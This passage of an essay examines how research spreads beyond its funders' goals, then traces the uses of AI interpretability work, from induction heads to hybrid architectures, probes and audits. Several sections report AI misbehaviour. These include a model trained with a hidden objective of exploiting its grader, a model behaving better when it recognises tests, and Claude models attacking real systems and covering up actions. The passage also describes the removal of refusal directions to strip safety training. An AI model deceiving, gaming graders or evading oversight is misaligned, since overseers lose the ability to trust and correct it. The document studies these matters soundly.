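A company that is good at basic research might also expand into more industries because of what it discovers. To deal with this, Akcigit and colleagues used France's nationalisations under President Mitterrand. After 1981 his government nationalised many companies, and the state merged often unrelated firms into conglomerates. In the 2000s, companies that had been partly state-owned in 1985 were still in about 1.5 more industries than others. When they used only the differences that came from this past state ownership, the estimated effect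 of being in more industries on basic research was more than twice as large. They adjusted for current state ownership, public subsidies and links with universities. But former state companies may also have kept a tradition of doing science for its own sake, which would make the effect look too large.

Akcigit and colleagues then built a model of the economy and adjusted the reach of basic research in it until the model's companies behaved like the French ones. In the best fit, every 100 basic discoveries had about 12 immediate applications beyond the one each has in its intended industry. The companies that paid for the research couldn't use most of these extra applications themselves. The paper's introduction gives this share as 68%, but a calculation later in the manuscript implies 89%.

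Twelve in 100 is surprisingly few, since it means about 90% of the immediate uses of basic research are in the industry it was meant for, compared with on-target shares of just under 40% for NIH and energy research. Much of the gap probably comes from how broadly the French industries are defined. One of the ten covers chemicals, metals and machinery together, so a new coating could move from paint to machine tools without counting as a spillover.

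The estimate also leaves out uses that managers didn't expect, because they wouldn't raise a research budget for a benefit they couldn't foresee. Nor does it show that applied research stays closer to its own industry, because Akcigit and colleagues assume in the main version of their model that it never leaves. The study is therefore good evidence that companies expect basic research to spread, but much weaker evidence of how far it spreads.

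Basic research also seems to keep helping its own industry for years. In Akcigit and colleagues' model, a basic discovery makes later applied improvements in the same product line about 58% larger for around eight and a half years. The figures come partly from French patents. For about seven years, patents that built on a public institution's patent tended to receive more citations than those that built on a company's patent. The study used public patents as a proxy for basic research, but the proxy is rough because public laboratories also do plenty of applied work.

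### Users who can pay, and users who can follow

A finding may be relevant to many problems but be used only on the few that somebody will pay to solve. *The Economics of Invention* (Nelson, 1959), a survey of earlier research, stresses that inventors respond strongly to expected profit. Demand affects how much an invention can earn, and the state of science affects how much it costs to develop. A new finding can therefore make several inventions cheaper to develop at once, and inventors will tend to pursue the ones they expect to earn the most.

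The economist Daron Acemoglu built this idea into a theory of *directed technical change*, in which inventors are drawn to large markets and to scarce goods that fetch high prices. He argued that so much technology of the late twentieth century favoured university graduates because their growing numbers created a bigger market for tools they could use. In 2004 he and Joshua Linn found a similar pattern in medicine. As the American population aged, drug companies brought out more new drugs of the kinds that the growing age groups used.

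William Perkin's purple dye is an older case. In the 1850s Perkin was one of many chemists trying to make an artificial version of quinine, the malaria medicine. He failed, but stumbled on a dye made from coal tar. Dressmakers wanted the dye and could pay for it, and coal-tar chemistry grew into a large dye industry. Chemists did not manage to make quinine from scratch until the 1940s. People with malaria needed quinine much more than anyone needed purple dresses, but a need attracts few inventors unless the people who have it, or a government or charity, can pay for a solution.

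Users must also be able to understand and apply a finding. Wesley Cohen and Daniel Levinthal argued in 1989 that a company's own research produces both inventions and the ability to recognise, absorb and use what other people discover, which they called *absorptive capacity*. On this view, a company may have to spend heavily on its own research before it can use a published finding, even one that is free to read. Industries that already have strong laboratories will therefore tend to use new findings more than other industries do, whoever the findings were meant for.

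Yaqub's example is neon lighting. In his account, William Ramsay made his newly discovered gases glow in front of about 500 people in 1912, and only Georges Claude saw that neon had a commercial future. At least one detail must be wrong, because Claude had already exhibited neon lamps in Paris in 1910. But Claude had an advantage over most people who had seen the gas glow, because he had helped found a company that liquefied air and produced neon as a by-product. Almost anyone else with the same idea would have struggled to get enough neon to try it.

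### Relevance times demand

A small model can combine these mechanisms. Call the funder's goal application A. *Relevance* is how much a finding helps with an application. *Demand* is the money behind that application, counting only users who are able to absorb the finding. Then:

share of uses going to A = (relevance to A × demand for A) ÷ (the sum of relevance × demand over all applications)

Suppose a finding is equally relevant to every application, so its relevance to each is 1. If demand for application A is 1 and demand for all the others adds up to 20, A gets 1 ÷ (1 + 20), or 4.8%, of the uses.

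Now suppose the funder aims the research at A, and this triples its relevance to A without changing anything else. A's share rises to 3 ÷ (3 + 20), or 13.0%. That is nearly triple its earlier share (a lift of 2.7), but 87% of the uses still go elsewhere. For A to get half of them, the finding would have to be 20 times as relevant to A as to each of the other applications. Raising demand for A from 1 to 20 would have the same effect, which is the advantage an army has as a buyer.

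The model also shows why general findings are hard to aim. If a law or an instrument is about equally relevant to every field, relevance cancels out of the formula, and each field's share of the uses depends only on how much money goes to it. A fact about one parasite's life cycle may be relevant to almost nothing except the disease the parasite causes, so even weak demand can give that disease most of the uses. But relevance can't make up for a complete lack of demand, which is why outside inventors made so little use of Bell's patents in telephones.

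Working backwards, the formula gives an estimate of how much more relevant a programme's findings were to its goal than they would have been without the aim:

gain in relevance = [on-target share ÷ (1 − on-target share)] ÷ [baseline share ÷ (1 − baseline share)]

For NIH research, with an on-target share of 39% and a rough baseline of 9%, the odds ratio is about 6.5. With a baseline of 20%, it would be only 2.6. For the energy department's small-business grants, with an on-target share of 37% and a baseline of 14%, it is about 3.6. These ratios are only as reliable as their baselines and, like lift, they include the effect of choosing scientists who were already working on the goal.

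The model does not account for access. A patent owner who refuses a licence, or an army that classifies a result, can prevent people from using a finding even when it is relevant to their work and they want it.

It also leaves out time. If A is a medicine that needs 15 years of development and trials, and the other applications are gadgets that take two years, a count after ten years would include no uses for A. Demand can also change over that time. Few people owned a car when Bénédictus dropped his flask in 1903.

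Finally, the model treats each use as separate, although one use can help or harm another. In the 1991 Gulf War, the US military was short of satellite-navigation receivers and bought thousands of civilian ones, which existed only because the technology had already spread to boating and surveying. But when farmers give antibiotics to healthy animals, they help resistant bacteria spread, and the same drugs then work less well for patients. For a funder who cares about medicine, this off-target use does more harm than a low on-target share would suggest.

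## Where have the findings of safety-motivated interpretability been used?

Nobody seems to have counted the uses of interpretability research, so there is no on-target share to compare with the 39% for the NIH. The closest thing to a count is *Mapping Technical Safety Research at AI Companies* (2024). It lists 19 papers by AI companies on *mechanistic interpretability*, the attempt to work out the individual steps of a model's internal computation, but it doesn't show who uses the research.

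The evidence is a set of well-known cases. Like the cases of the Javelin and ARPANET, they can show how a use came about but not how common it is. They may also overstate how much of the research is used for safety, because AI companies describe interpretability work in the safety reports they publish on new models but have good reason not to disclose a technique that makes training cheaper.

### A circuit that copies

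The best-documented case starts at Anthropic in March 2022 with *In-context Learning and Induction Heads*, by Olsson, Elhage and colleagues. They gave safety as their reason for the work, arguing that if researchers understood the structures behind a model's outputs, they might be able to fix present problems more systematically and anticipate those of stronger models.

A language model reads text as *tokens*, which are words or parts of words, and predicts the next one. Most language models are *transformers*, which use a mechanism called *attention*. At each token, components called attention heads copy information from the relevant earlier tokens.

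Suppose the text so far is "Ada Lovelace wrote to Babbage. Ada", and each word is one token. "Lovelace" is a sensible guess for the next token, and two attention heads working together can produce it:

1. The first head copies information from each token to the one after it. The position of "Lovelace" now holds a record that "Ada" came just before.
2. At the second "Ada", the other head searches for a position with that record, finds "Lovelace", and makes "Lovelace" more likely as the next token.

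The second head is the *induction head*. The rule works for any pair of tokens, even random ones that never appeared together in training. Olsson and colleagues suggested that a looser version, which also matches similar tokens, accounts for most of *in-context learning*, a model's ability to use earlier text to predict later text.

Olsson and colleagues studied 34 transformers and disabled attention heads in more than 50,000 experiments. In-context learning improved sharply during the same short period early in training when induction heads formed. When they altered the architecture so that the heads formed at a different time, the timing of the improvement changed too. They rated their evidence as strong and causal for small models made only of attention layers. For large models, their evidence that induction heads account for most in-context learning was mainly correlational.

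The sudden change interested them for safety reasons as well, because a dangerous ability might appear just as abruptly.

### From a finding to an architecture

Nine months later, Fu, Dao and colleagues (2022), in *Hungry Hungry Hippos*, used this work to design a competitor to the transformer. Attention compares every token with every earlier one, so doubling the length of a text roughly quadruples the work. *State space models* avoid this by keeping a running summary of fixed size:

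new state = A × old state + B × new token

output = C × new state + D × new token

These models needed little compute to run on long texts but were worse than transformers at modeling language. To find out why, Fu and colleagues used two small tests, citing Olsson and colleagues' argument that such tasks explain most in-context learning. In one test, the model has to recall which token followed a special marker. In the other, called *associative recall*, it is given a string such as "a 2 c 4 b 3 d 1 a" and has to output "2".

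Existing state space models did badly. Fu and colleagues concluded that these models lacked two abilities: remembering what came after a particular token, and comparing tokens across a text. They designed a new layer, H3, to provide both:

output = Q ⊙ long memory(short memory(K) ⊙ V)

Q, K and V are three transformed copies of the input, and ⊙ is element-by-element multiplication. In the example, the short memory still holds "a" when "2" arrives, so the first multiplication passes "2" into the long memory. When "a" appears again at the end, the second multiplication retrieves "2".

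Fu and colleagues gave the tests to two-layer models. They then trained 12-layer models on real text and measured their *perplexity*, which is lower when a model predicts the next token better.

| Model | Marker test | Associative recall | Perplexity | Perplexity with two attention layers added |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| S4D (older state space model) | 35.6% | 86.0% | 24.9 | – |
| Gated State Spaces (older state space model) | 6.8% | 78.0% | 24.0 | 19.8 |
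| H3 | 100% | 99.8% | 21.0 | 19.6 |
| Transformer | 100% | 100% | 20.6 | – |

H3 nearly matched the transformer, and a hybrid of H3 with two attention layers beat it. Safety research had spilled over into capabilities in less than a year.

The last column makes the spillover look smaller, though. Gated State Spaces had almost completely failed the marker test, but with two attention layers it did nearly as well as the H3 hybrid. Most of the hybrid's advantage therefore seems to come from adding some attention, which didn't require knowing about induction heads.

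Associative recall wasn't new either. *Zoology* (Arora, Eyuboglu and colleagues, 2023) traces the idea back to 1969, and other designers had already used versions of the test. Olsson and colleagues mainly gave people a reason to think the test mattered for language.

### Did the advance survive scaling?

AI safety researchers argued about H3. Some saw it as the first real example of interpretability making AI more capable. Others replied that earlier papers had also credited interpretability with inspiring improvements, but that those improvements had not lasted as models grew, and none had reached the best models. Their reply fits the computer scientist Rich Sutton's "bitter lesson", that clever structures designed by people usually lose to general methods with more computing power.

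Evidence from the next year supported the reply. *Hyena Hierarchy* (2023) had followed H3 with another architecture and a larger set of small tests, which it called "mechanistic design" benchmarks. Arora and colleagues then trained 17 models on the same data, including H3, Hyena and transformers, and the transformers still performed better. On average, 82% of the gap came from the 6.4% of tokens that a model could predict by recalling a pair of tokens from earlier in the text, the ability H3 was supposed to have. A transformer with 70 million *parameters* (the adjustable numbers in a model) did better on these tokens than a Hyena model with 1.4 billion.

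Arora and colleagues found that the small tests had been too easy. H3 had passed a test inspired by interpretability without fully gaining the ability it was meant to measure. Each text in the tests contained one question, always in the same place, and used a vocabulary of fewer than 50 tokens. Real text requires many recalls, at varying distances and from a much larger vocabulary.

But designers kept improving state space models. In the same month, *Mamba* (Gu and Dao, 2023) introduced a new architecture, again guided partly by the induction-head test. Dao had also co-led the work on H3, whose design Mamba simplifies. Older state space models treat every token in the same way, whereas Mamba adjusts its calculation to each token, so it can store a name and ignore filler. A Mamba model with 3 billion parameters matched transformers twice its size.

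Yang, Kautz and Hatamizadeh (2024), in *Gated Delta Networks*, combined ideas from Mamba's successor and from *linear attention*, a cheaper form of attention that also keeps a memory of fixed size. Their model, Gated DeltaNet, stores each value v under a key k in a memory S:

new S = α × old S × (I − β × k × kᵀ) + β × v × kᵀ

I is the identity matrix, which leaves the memory unchanged. The number α, between 0 and 1, controls how much of the whole memory fades at each step, while β controls how far the new value replaces what the memory held under the same key. For example, if Ada is in London early in a text and in Paris later, the model can replace "London" with "Paris" without erasing what it has stored about Babbage. The replacement rule dates from 1960, long before anyone did interpretability research for AI safety.

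The clearest trace of induction heads in these newer models is the *short convolution*, a small component that blends each token with the few before it. *DeltaNet Explained (Part III)*, a blog post about the model that Gated DeltaNet extends, describes it as a more general version of H3's short memory and suggests that it works because it lets one layer do what an induction head needs two layers to do. In a model with 340 million parameters, removing the short convolution lowered the average score on retrieval tests from 22.7 to 18.6. Returning to an older way of processing the keys and queries had a larger effect, lowering the score to 11.5.

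Designers might have found the short convolution anyway. *Why Add Short Conv to Linear Attention?* (Su, 2025) explains it without mentioning induction heads. If a key and its value come from the same token, the memory has little to learn, but mixing in the previous token lets it learn which tokens tend to follow which. In the example about Ada, this would store "Lovelace" under "Ada", much as the first step of the induction circuit does. RWKV, another family of models, has a closely related component.

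### What today's models owe to it

By 2026, descendants of this work were in large commercial models. In *Kimi Linear*, Zhang, Lin and colleagues (2025) extended Gated DeltaNet and built a hybrid model with 48 billion parameters. It beat a full-attention model trained the same way and needed up to 75% less memory to store earlier text. The Chinese company Moonshot released Kimi K3, which has 2.8 trillion parameters, in July 2026. *Kimi K3 Architecture Notes* describes it as essentially a scaled-up version of Kimi Linear. Of its 93 main layers, 69 use Kimi Linear's linear attention, and November's K3.1 Pro kept all 69. According to *Kimi K3 Reveals How a Giant Frontier AI Model Works*, K3 came just behind GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Fable 5 on many benchmarks.

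Companies other than Moonshot also use such designs. Alibaba's Qwen3.5 has three Gated DeltaNet layers for every full attention layer, according to *Massive Activations in Hybrid Linear Attention Large Language Models* (2026). Nvidia's *Nemotron 3 Ultra* (2026) describes a 550-billion-parameter model that combines Mamba and attention. Interconnects' *Olmo Hybrid and future LLM architectures* lists Granite as another model with Mamba layers.

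So something from this line of work has now survived scaling, though the research on induction heads probably contributed only a little to these models. Fu and colleagues designed H3 so that a layer without attention could do the retrieval itself. But *Who Asks, Who Answers* (2026) found that in hybrid models, the ordinary attention layers still do the retrieval, while the linear layers help determine what to look for.

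H3 also came with fast code for graphics chips, which had nothing to do with interpretability. *Advancing Intelligent Sequence Modeling* (2025) calls this code a direct ancestor of the code behind later state space models. Companies would have had a reason to look for alternatives to attention even if nobody had discovered induction heads, because attention takes so much computation on long texts.

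*Beyond Standard LLMs* reports that MiniMax used linear attention in its M1 model but went back to full attention in M2. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google don't publish the full designs of their best models, so outsiders can't check how much those models draw on H3.

### Does a narrower question keep findings on target?

In the same argument over H3, one safety researcher compared Anthropic's exploratory interpretability work with another group's. Anthropic had tried to understand transformers in general, and its work had helped people design new architectures. The other group had set out to understand what models value and had produced *activation steering*, a way to change a model's behaviour while it runs.

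In a simple version of steering, researchers give a model the word "love" and then the word "hate", and subtract its internal activity for "hate" from its activity for "love". Adding the difference to the model's activity while it writes something else tends to make the text more affectionate. Alex Turner and colleagues published the method in 2023.

The researcher argued that a general finding will mostly help capabilities, because more people work on capabilities than on alignment and capabilities are easier to improve. A finding about a model's values has fewer uses in capabilities work. This is the last section's model of relevance and demand applied to AI. The researcher concluded that interpretability should concentrate on values and other subjects directly related to alignment.

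Two projects are weak evidence for this, and other participants pointed out that exploratory work had also led to an alignment method. Kenneth Li and colleagues trained a small model to predict moves in the board game Othello and found that it represented the state of the board internally. According to one participant, that work inspired a method for steering language models towards true answers. The method raised one model's share of truthful answers on a standard test from 32.5% to 65.1%.

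Another participant questioned whether capabilities gain more just because they are easier to improve. If there are already many ways to make a model more capable, one more may add little, while a single workable method for alignment could matter a great deal. Exploratory research may also help with problems that nobody yet knows to target.

People have used later work on steering to remove the safety training from AI models. In 2024 Andy Arditi and colleagues found that in each of 13 open chat models, refusal of harmful requests depended on a single direction in the model's internal activity. Removing that direction made the models answer harmful requests and barely affected their other abilities. People have since used the technique on models they can download.

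Arditi and colleagues asked a narrow question about a safety behaviour, but the answer was also useful to people who wanted to remove it. A narrow aim may make a finding less useful for building stronger models, but it doesn't prevent harmful uses. Researchers disagree about whether to publish such findings.

### Checking and monitoring models

Safety researchers have used interpretability to audit models. In 2025 Samuel Marks and colleagues at Anthropic trained a model with the hidden objective of exploiting flaws in the system that graded its answers. They asked four teams to find out what was wrong with it. The three teams with access to the model's internals and its training data found the objective. The fourth, which could only send the model questions, failed. Interpretability tools and searches of the training data both helped, so the result doesn't show what interpretability would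 have achieved alone.

Anthropic has also used interpretability to decide how far to trust its own safety tests. A model may behave well because it recognises a test, in which case its good behaviour is weak evidence of what it will do elsewhere. Anthropic reported in the system card for Claude Sonnet 4.5, published in September 2025, that it had found internal patterns linked to recognising artificial situations. When its researchers suppressed these patterns, the model misbehaved more often in some tests. The ordinary tests had therefore made the model look somewhat better than it was. This use is clearly on-target because it affected how Anthropic judged a model it was about to release.

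Other groups use *probes*, simple programs that learn to recognise a pattern in a model's internal activity. In a 2025 study, Nicholas Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues at Apollo Research, an AI safety organisation, trained probes to detect deception in a version of Meta's Llama model. When they set the threshold so that the probe wrongly flagged 1% of ordinary conversations, it caught 95% to 99% of the deceptive answers in scenarios that researchers had set up. The team thought the probes weren't yet good enough to be a reliable defence.

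Google DeepMind has gone further and put probes into a product. In January 2026, its researchers described building probes to detect misuse of Gemini. Probes that worked on short texts often failed on long ones, so the researchers redesigned them, and Google used what they learned in the public versions of Gemini. Misuse is a different problem from alignment, but a funder of AI safety would probably count this as serving its goal.

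Probing didn't begin as safety research. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026), a survey of mechanistic interpretability for safety, describes how it became popular between 2016 and 2019 among researchers who wanted to know what language models had learned about grammar. The safety tool that Google now runs on a commercial product therefore came partly from curiosity about syntax, which fits Bush's argument for basic research.

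None of this shows how much safer interpretability has made AI. Barez and colleagues say it is unclear whether current mechanistic methods can deal with the serious failures that behavioural tests miss. They also warn that the research could create false confidence based on a partial or wrong understanding of a model. A probe that misses a deceptive model could do harm if a company relied on it instead of taking other precautions.

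Researchers' plans mix safety with capabilities. *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (2025) lists questions about predicting what AI systems will do, including whether researchers could prove that a model lacks a particular dangerous capability and whether they could design training data that reliably produces a capability they want. An answer to the second question would help anyone who trains models, whatever their purpose.

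### Training, products and biology

Developers can use interpretability during training as well as afterwards. In 2025, Runjin Chen and colleagues, working with Anthropic, published a method for finding directions in a model's internal activity that correspond to traits such as flattery or inventing facts. They used these directions to identify training examples that would strengthen an unwanted trait. They also found that steering a model towards the trait during training could make it less likely to acquire the trait permanently.

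This is both alignment work and product development, since customers don't want a model that flatters them or makes things up. Such uses make an on-target share hard to define, because a company might count a reduction in invented facts as safety, while someone worried about capabilities would count it as making the product better and easier to sell.

Other uses are more plainly commercial. In 2025, Goodfire, a company that sells interpretability tools, worked with the Japanese online retailer Rakuten to detect personal information in messages to Rakuten's AI assistant. They used a *sparse autoencoder*, a tool that separates a model's internal activity into many simpler features, some of which people can recognise. One feature might respond to names and another to addresses.

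Sparse autoencoders have also been used in biology. Elana Simon and James Zou applied them to a model trained on protein sequences and found features that matched known parts of proteins, such as the sites where other molecules attach. Sometimes a feature responded to a protein whose database entry didn't list the matching part, and some of these proteins turned out to have it.

In January 2026 Goodfire and the biotechnology company Prima Mente reported that a model for detecting Alzheimer's disease from fragments of DNA in the blood relied heavily on the lengths of the fragments. This gave them a possible new sign of the disease to test in patients. The result is early, and doctors can't yet use it for diagnosis.

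These uses fit Rosenberg's observation that instruments developed in one field get used in others. Anthropic and others developed sparse autoencoders for language models largely for safety, but as Barez and colleagues point out, the method builds on decades of work on sparse coding. Some of that work came from neuroscientists studying how the brain processes images. The technique has therefore moved from vision research to AI safety and then to protein research.

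They also complicate the first section's example, in which every off-target use of interpretability was for improving capabilities. A new test for Alzheimer's would also be off target for a safety funder, but few people would object to it. A count that only separated safety uses from all others would put a medical discovery and a stronger AI model in the same category.

### What the US government asked for

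Governments have had their own reasons for wanting to understand AI. From 2017 to 2021, DARPA ran a programme called Explainable AI to develop systems that could explain their decisions to users, such as an intelligence analyst deciding whether to trust a flagged image or an operator supervising a drone. This is a different and narrower goal than finding out whether a model has hidden aims, because an explanation can help a user without revealing everything the model computes.

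David Gunning, who had started the programme, and three colleagues reviewed it in 2021. They found that users generally preferred systems that explained their decisions to systems that only gave an answer. Explanations improved people's performance mainly when the task was hard enough to make the explanation worth reading. They also concluded that no single method would suit every user, because a developer and a soldier need different explanations.

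The programme tested its systems on people, which few interpretability projects do. But the retrospective mostly reports what the research teams built and how users responded in experiments. It doesn't trace which findings the armed forces adopted, or how many ended up in civilian products. Tracing this would have been a useful test of whether aiming research at a goal changes who uses its findings, because a military agency ran the programme with a stated goal.

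In July 2025 the US government's AI Action Plan asked DARPA to lead another programme, covering interpretability, methods for controlling AI systems, and their resistance to attack. DARPA was to work with the National Science Foundation and the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, part of the Commerce Department. According to the plan, developers often can't explain why a model produced a particular output, which makes it hard to rely on AI in defence and other work where lives are at stake. The plan set no budget or deadline, and any research that follows from it will be too recent for anyone to trace its uses.

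The plan's goal also changes what counts as a spillover. If interpretability made a model predictable enough for the military to use in a weapon, DARPA would have met its goal. A charity that had paid for the same research to reduce the dangers of AI might see that as a use it had hoped to avoid.

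## What can interpretability researchers and funders do to steer the uses?

A charity that funds interpretability research to make AI safer can choose the problem, say how researchers should solve it, help create a user for the results, or limit who sees them. Earlier funders tried all four, so their experience gives some idea of what to expect. But they funded work on drugs, missiles and telephones, so some of that experience may not carry over to AI.

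### Does the comparison with older science hold?

Interpretability findings can be used much sooner than the research without a mission in TRACES, which peaked 20 to 30 years before the innovation that drew on it. H3 appeared nine months after Anthropic's paper on induction heads, and *Interpretability Externalities Case Study* notes that the Hyena paper credited the same work. Two cases can't establish a typical lag, and the slower uses of a 2022 paper haven't had time to happen. But if lags of a year or two are common, a funder can trace how a programme's findings are used while the programme is still running and change course, though it also has less time to prepare for a harmful use.

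AI companies also do safety and capabilities research in the same organization. Bell Labs is the nearest precedent, because its scientists ate lunch with the engineers who developed telephone equipment. In such an organization, a finding can reach the people who build products before anyone decides whether to publish it. Commenters on *Should we publish mechanistic interpretability research?* (Hobbhahn and Chan, 2023) disagreed about whether this arrangement also affects what researchers study. One guessed that Anthropic's interpretability team felt substantial pressure to do work that excited colleagues, which often means work connected to capabilities. Another thought the team chose its directions almost freely, but neither gave evidence from inside the team.

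Most of the numbers for medicine and defence came from patents, which would miss most uses of interpretability. Those uses are also harder to tell apart, because the same change to a model can make it both safer and more useful.

In other ways, interpretability resembles the older research that spread most widely. Researchers have already taken sparse autoencoders from language models to proteins, much as scientific instruments moved between fields. Outsiders want the tools and can pay for them. According to The Information's *OpenAI Explored $5 Billion–Plus Acquisition of Startup That Decodes How AI ‘Thinks’* (2026), OpenAI's leaders talked to Goodfire several times while their staff were trying to work out how OpenAI's AI had caused security breaches. Researchers also share much of their work freely. In *Circuits Updates*, Ayonrinde and Lindsey (2026) released the code, the finished tools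 and an online demonstration of a method for reading the concepts a model represents partway through its computation.

Work aimed only at improving performance can also help interpretability researchers. In *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, Cammarata returns to InceptionV1, an early image model in which almost no neurons in the last layer made sense to researchers. Later designers changed the architecture of such models so that deep layers would learn better. Cammarata found that with those changes, and the same model size and training data, 99% to 100% of the last layer's neurons were easy to interpret. A safety funder that credits every safety use to its own grants will therefore overestimate what it achieved, because some of those uses would have happened without them.

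The explanations behind the older numbers should apply to interpretability better than the numbers themselves, and the NIH's 39% doesn't predict what will happen there. Who can use a finding, who will pay to use it and how widely it applies all seem to matter in AI too.

### Choosing problems specific to safety

Narrow findings tend to be used within their own subject, so a funder might support only questions that matter mainly to safety. Hobbhahn and Chan ranked interpretability projects by risk in roughly this way. They thought fundamental insights into how networks work were the riskiest, because these can change how people design or train models. They considered detection methods, such as probes, less risky, and finding one more circuit of a known kind barely risky.

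But even a narrow tool can help capabilities. Besides insights that improve a model directly and insights that inspire somebody else's design, Hobbhahn and Chan describe a third route, which is faster trial and error. If a tool reliably shows whether a model has learned a concept, developers can adjust the training and check again much sooner, even if the tool was built to look for deception.

Lucius Bushnaq, one of the researchers whose opinions Hobbhahn and Chan collected, doubts that anyone can separate the two ends. He thinks alignment will probably require understanding networks well enough to write a program by hand that performs about as well as GPT-2, an early language model, without training it. Somebody with that understanding could probably also design much better networks. A commenter makes the same point by arguing that quantum mechanics has no separate branches for bombs and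 reactors.

If this is right, better understanding increases a finding's relevance to safety and to capabilities by about the same factor, so each one's share stays the same however carefully funders target their research. Some findings do seem more specific. Removing the direction that controls refusal barely changes a model's other abilities, so the finding is little help in building a stronger model. Bushnaq could reply that such findings are also too shallow to solve alignment. Nobody has measured whether deeper findings are equally specific.

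The drawback of this choice is that a narrow funder turns down general research, as the Air Force did with its work on detecting viruses under the Mansfield Amendment. A safety funder who rejects every project that might help capabilities could make the same mistake, and might end up with very few findings, even if a high share of them are on target.

A funder also can't easily pay people with other interests to do specific work. A commenter at the University of Melbourne expected that colleagues persuaded to take up interpretability would drift towards the parts that also advance capabilities, because those are interesting and bring status, but still preferred this to the colleagues' current work. The prediction fits the evidence from the NIH, where scientists changed their topics only slightly to get a grant. A funder who wants research on deception will probably do better by hiring people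 who already study it, as Bell Labs did for its chosen fields, than by advertising for people to switch to it.

### Setting the goal and leaving the route open

The Air Force got more military contracts and more patents from its open calls than from its detailed ones. There is no comparison as good for interpretability, but one large team has described what happened when it stopped committing to a method.

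Google DeepMind's interpretability team used to aim to reverse-engineer neural networks completely. Nanda, Engels and colleagues (2025) explain why they gave this up in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*. They now pick a goal on the way to safe AI, which they call a North Star, such as stopping models from acting differently during tests. Then they find a *proxy task*, a measurable version of the problem that they can attempt on today's models. They are willing to use any method, and they try the simplest first.

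Their main regret is spending much of 2024 on sparse autoencoders. The team measured progress by how accurately a small number of features could reproduce a model's internal activity. Accuracy improved, but nobody knew how much a given improvement mattered. They learned much more from trying real tasks. For example, they had expected probes built from these features to work better on unfamiliar text, but the probes mostly didn't. They still think sparse autoencoders are good for discovering things nobody was looking for, but not good enough to justify the effort the field was putting into them.

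Anthropic's work on suppressing Claude Sonnet 4.5's recognition of tests is another example. The model's measured rate of misbehaviour on Anthropic's existing alignment tests had fallen to 0%, but it rose to about 8% after the researchers subtracted a steering direction. They had made the direction from a single pair of contrasting prompts, and sparse autoencoders did no better. A funder who had asked in 2024 for more accurate sparse autoencoders would probably have got them, but would have been in the same position as the Air Force when it asked for a substitute for silver paint.

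A proxy task can still mislead researchers. Nanda and colleagues imagine a lie detector that catches only models that openly admit they are about to lie. It would score perfectly on a test containing only such cases and miss a model that lied strategically.

A measurable task also doesn't ensure that the results are useful only for safety. In a project the team supervised, researchers compared a *reasoning model*, which works through a problem at length before answering, with the base model it was trained from. The two differed most at the start of certain sentences, such as those beginning with "Wait", where the reasoning model goes back to check itself. When the researchers let the base model write and used the reasoning model only to decide when to go back, they recovered a substantial part of the reasoning model's performance. This was a good test of whether they understood what reasoning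 training does, but a company looking for a cheaper way to make models reason could find it just as interesting.

The open route spends money on methods that fail, while requiring measurable tasks rules out research that has nothing to measure yet. Nanda and colleagues want work to produce useful results within about ten years, and preferably within two to five, in case very powerful AI arrives that soon. They allow about two weeks for curiosity-driven work before looking for signs of progress.

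Jack Lindsey, whose team at Anthropic did the work on Sonnet 4.5, is warier of such tasks and prefers to use them as a final check. That work began when somebody wondered what would happen if they steered the model towards treating its situation as real use. In another project, on what makes up a chatbot's "assistant" character, the researchers spent a month or two trying things without a clear goal. Nanda and colleagues admire the results but warn others against copying the method, because Lindsey's team is among the first to see inside each new Anthropic model and has unusually good judgement. Bell Labs could give its researchers similar freedom because it had already picked the people and the field.

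### Is complete understanding still worth paying for?

People also disagree about whether funders should pay for interpretability at all. In 2023 the AI safety researcher Charbel-Raphaël Segerie reviewed the ways interpretability was supposed to reduce AI risks and rejected almost all of them. Segerie argued that researchers were nowhere near able to audit a model for deception, and that simpler methods could do much of what interpretability was meant to do. Segerie also argued that the research might do harm by advancing AI capabilities or giving people a false sense of control.

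*How useful is mechanistic interpretability?*, a dialogue between researchers, is also sceptical of ambitious reverse-engineering. One sceptical speaker roughly estimates that an explanation covering less than 98% of GPT-4's performance describes a model no better than GPT-3.5. An explanation covering 90% could therefore leave out everything that makes GPT-4 more dangerous. Another speaker replies that GPT-4's advantage may lie in a few crucial places, which a partial explanation could still capture. The sceptic still thinks Segerie went too far in extending doubts about full reverse-engineering to more modest ways of using a model's internals, and adds that some funding should go to speculative research even when nobody can say exactly how it will help.

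The ambitious side has since produced some encouraging results. In 2023, an automated OpenAI study that Cammarata had started could interpret only about 1.7% of a language model's neurons, even by its most generous measure. From a preliminary check of a newer open model, Cammarata now estimates that roughly 90% of its neurons have one main function and only 2% to 4% remain unexplained. The estimate depends on what counts as a single function, and knowing what each neuron does is still far from knowing what the whole model will do. *Datasets Determine the Difficulty of Interpretability* (testingthewaters, 2026) adds that outsiders can't tell whether the methods work on models whose designs companies keep secret.

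The Alignment Research Center, a non-profit group, is pursuing a different ambitious plan. Winer (2026), in *A Mike's-Eye View of ARC's Research*, describes a sequence in which researchers would:

1. watch a model's training to detect each new piece of structure as the model acquires it;
2. use that structure to improve a program that estimates how the model behaves;
3. use the program to estimate a quantity such as the probability of a catastrophic failure;
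4. train the model to make that estimate smaller.

Ordinary testing struggles to find rare failures. If a model fails catastrophically once in 100 million conversations, a test of a million conversations has about a 99% chance of finding nothing. An estimate based on the model's internal workings wouldn't require observing a failure first. Estimating how often a model will cause a disaster is a goal highly specific to safety, but the same method might also estimate how often the model will get a customer's tax return wrong.

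Potts, a Stanford researcher, defends the field on different grounds. *Assessing skeptical views of interpretability research* credits long study of attention mechanisms with many fundamental improvements to models, and calls for methods that lead clearly from analysis to improvement. This is a reasonable answer to anyone who thinks interpretability is useless, but for a funder who is paying only for safety, those improvements are also spillovers.

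Anthropic, long the organisation best known for the ambitious programme, has shifted towards research that can be used sooner. Lindsey (2026) writes in *Interpretability team priorities update* that the company's interpretability team used to focus on fully understanding neural networks by breaking them into parts. Over the past year it has turned to research likely to help safety work immediately or within 6 to 18 months. One reason is that newer models do more of their thinking without writing it down, so people who monitor only the written reasoning may miss more. Another is that Claude models have attacked real systems and tried to cover up things they weren't allowed to do, and investigators need to know what a model was "thinking" at the time. The team is keeping some basic research on how models think and how training generalises.

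Two of the field's leading teams have therefore moved in the same direction within about a year. Going by Hindsight and TRACES, they will probably see their results used sooner, but may miss slower, unaimed work that later turns out to matter. A charity can choose differently. The companies have the newest models, urgent problems and good reason to pay for quick results, so a grant for similar work may add little to what they would do anyway. A grant could add more where companies are pulling back, although outsiders would have to do that research on models they can download.

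### Building the first user

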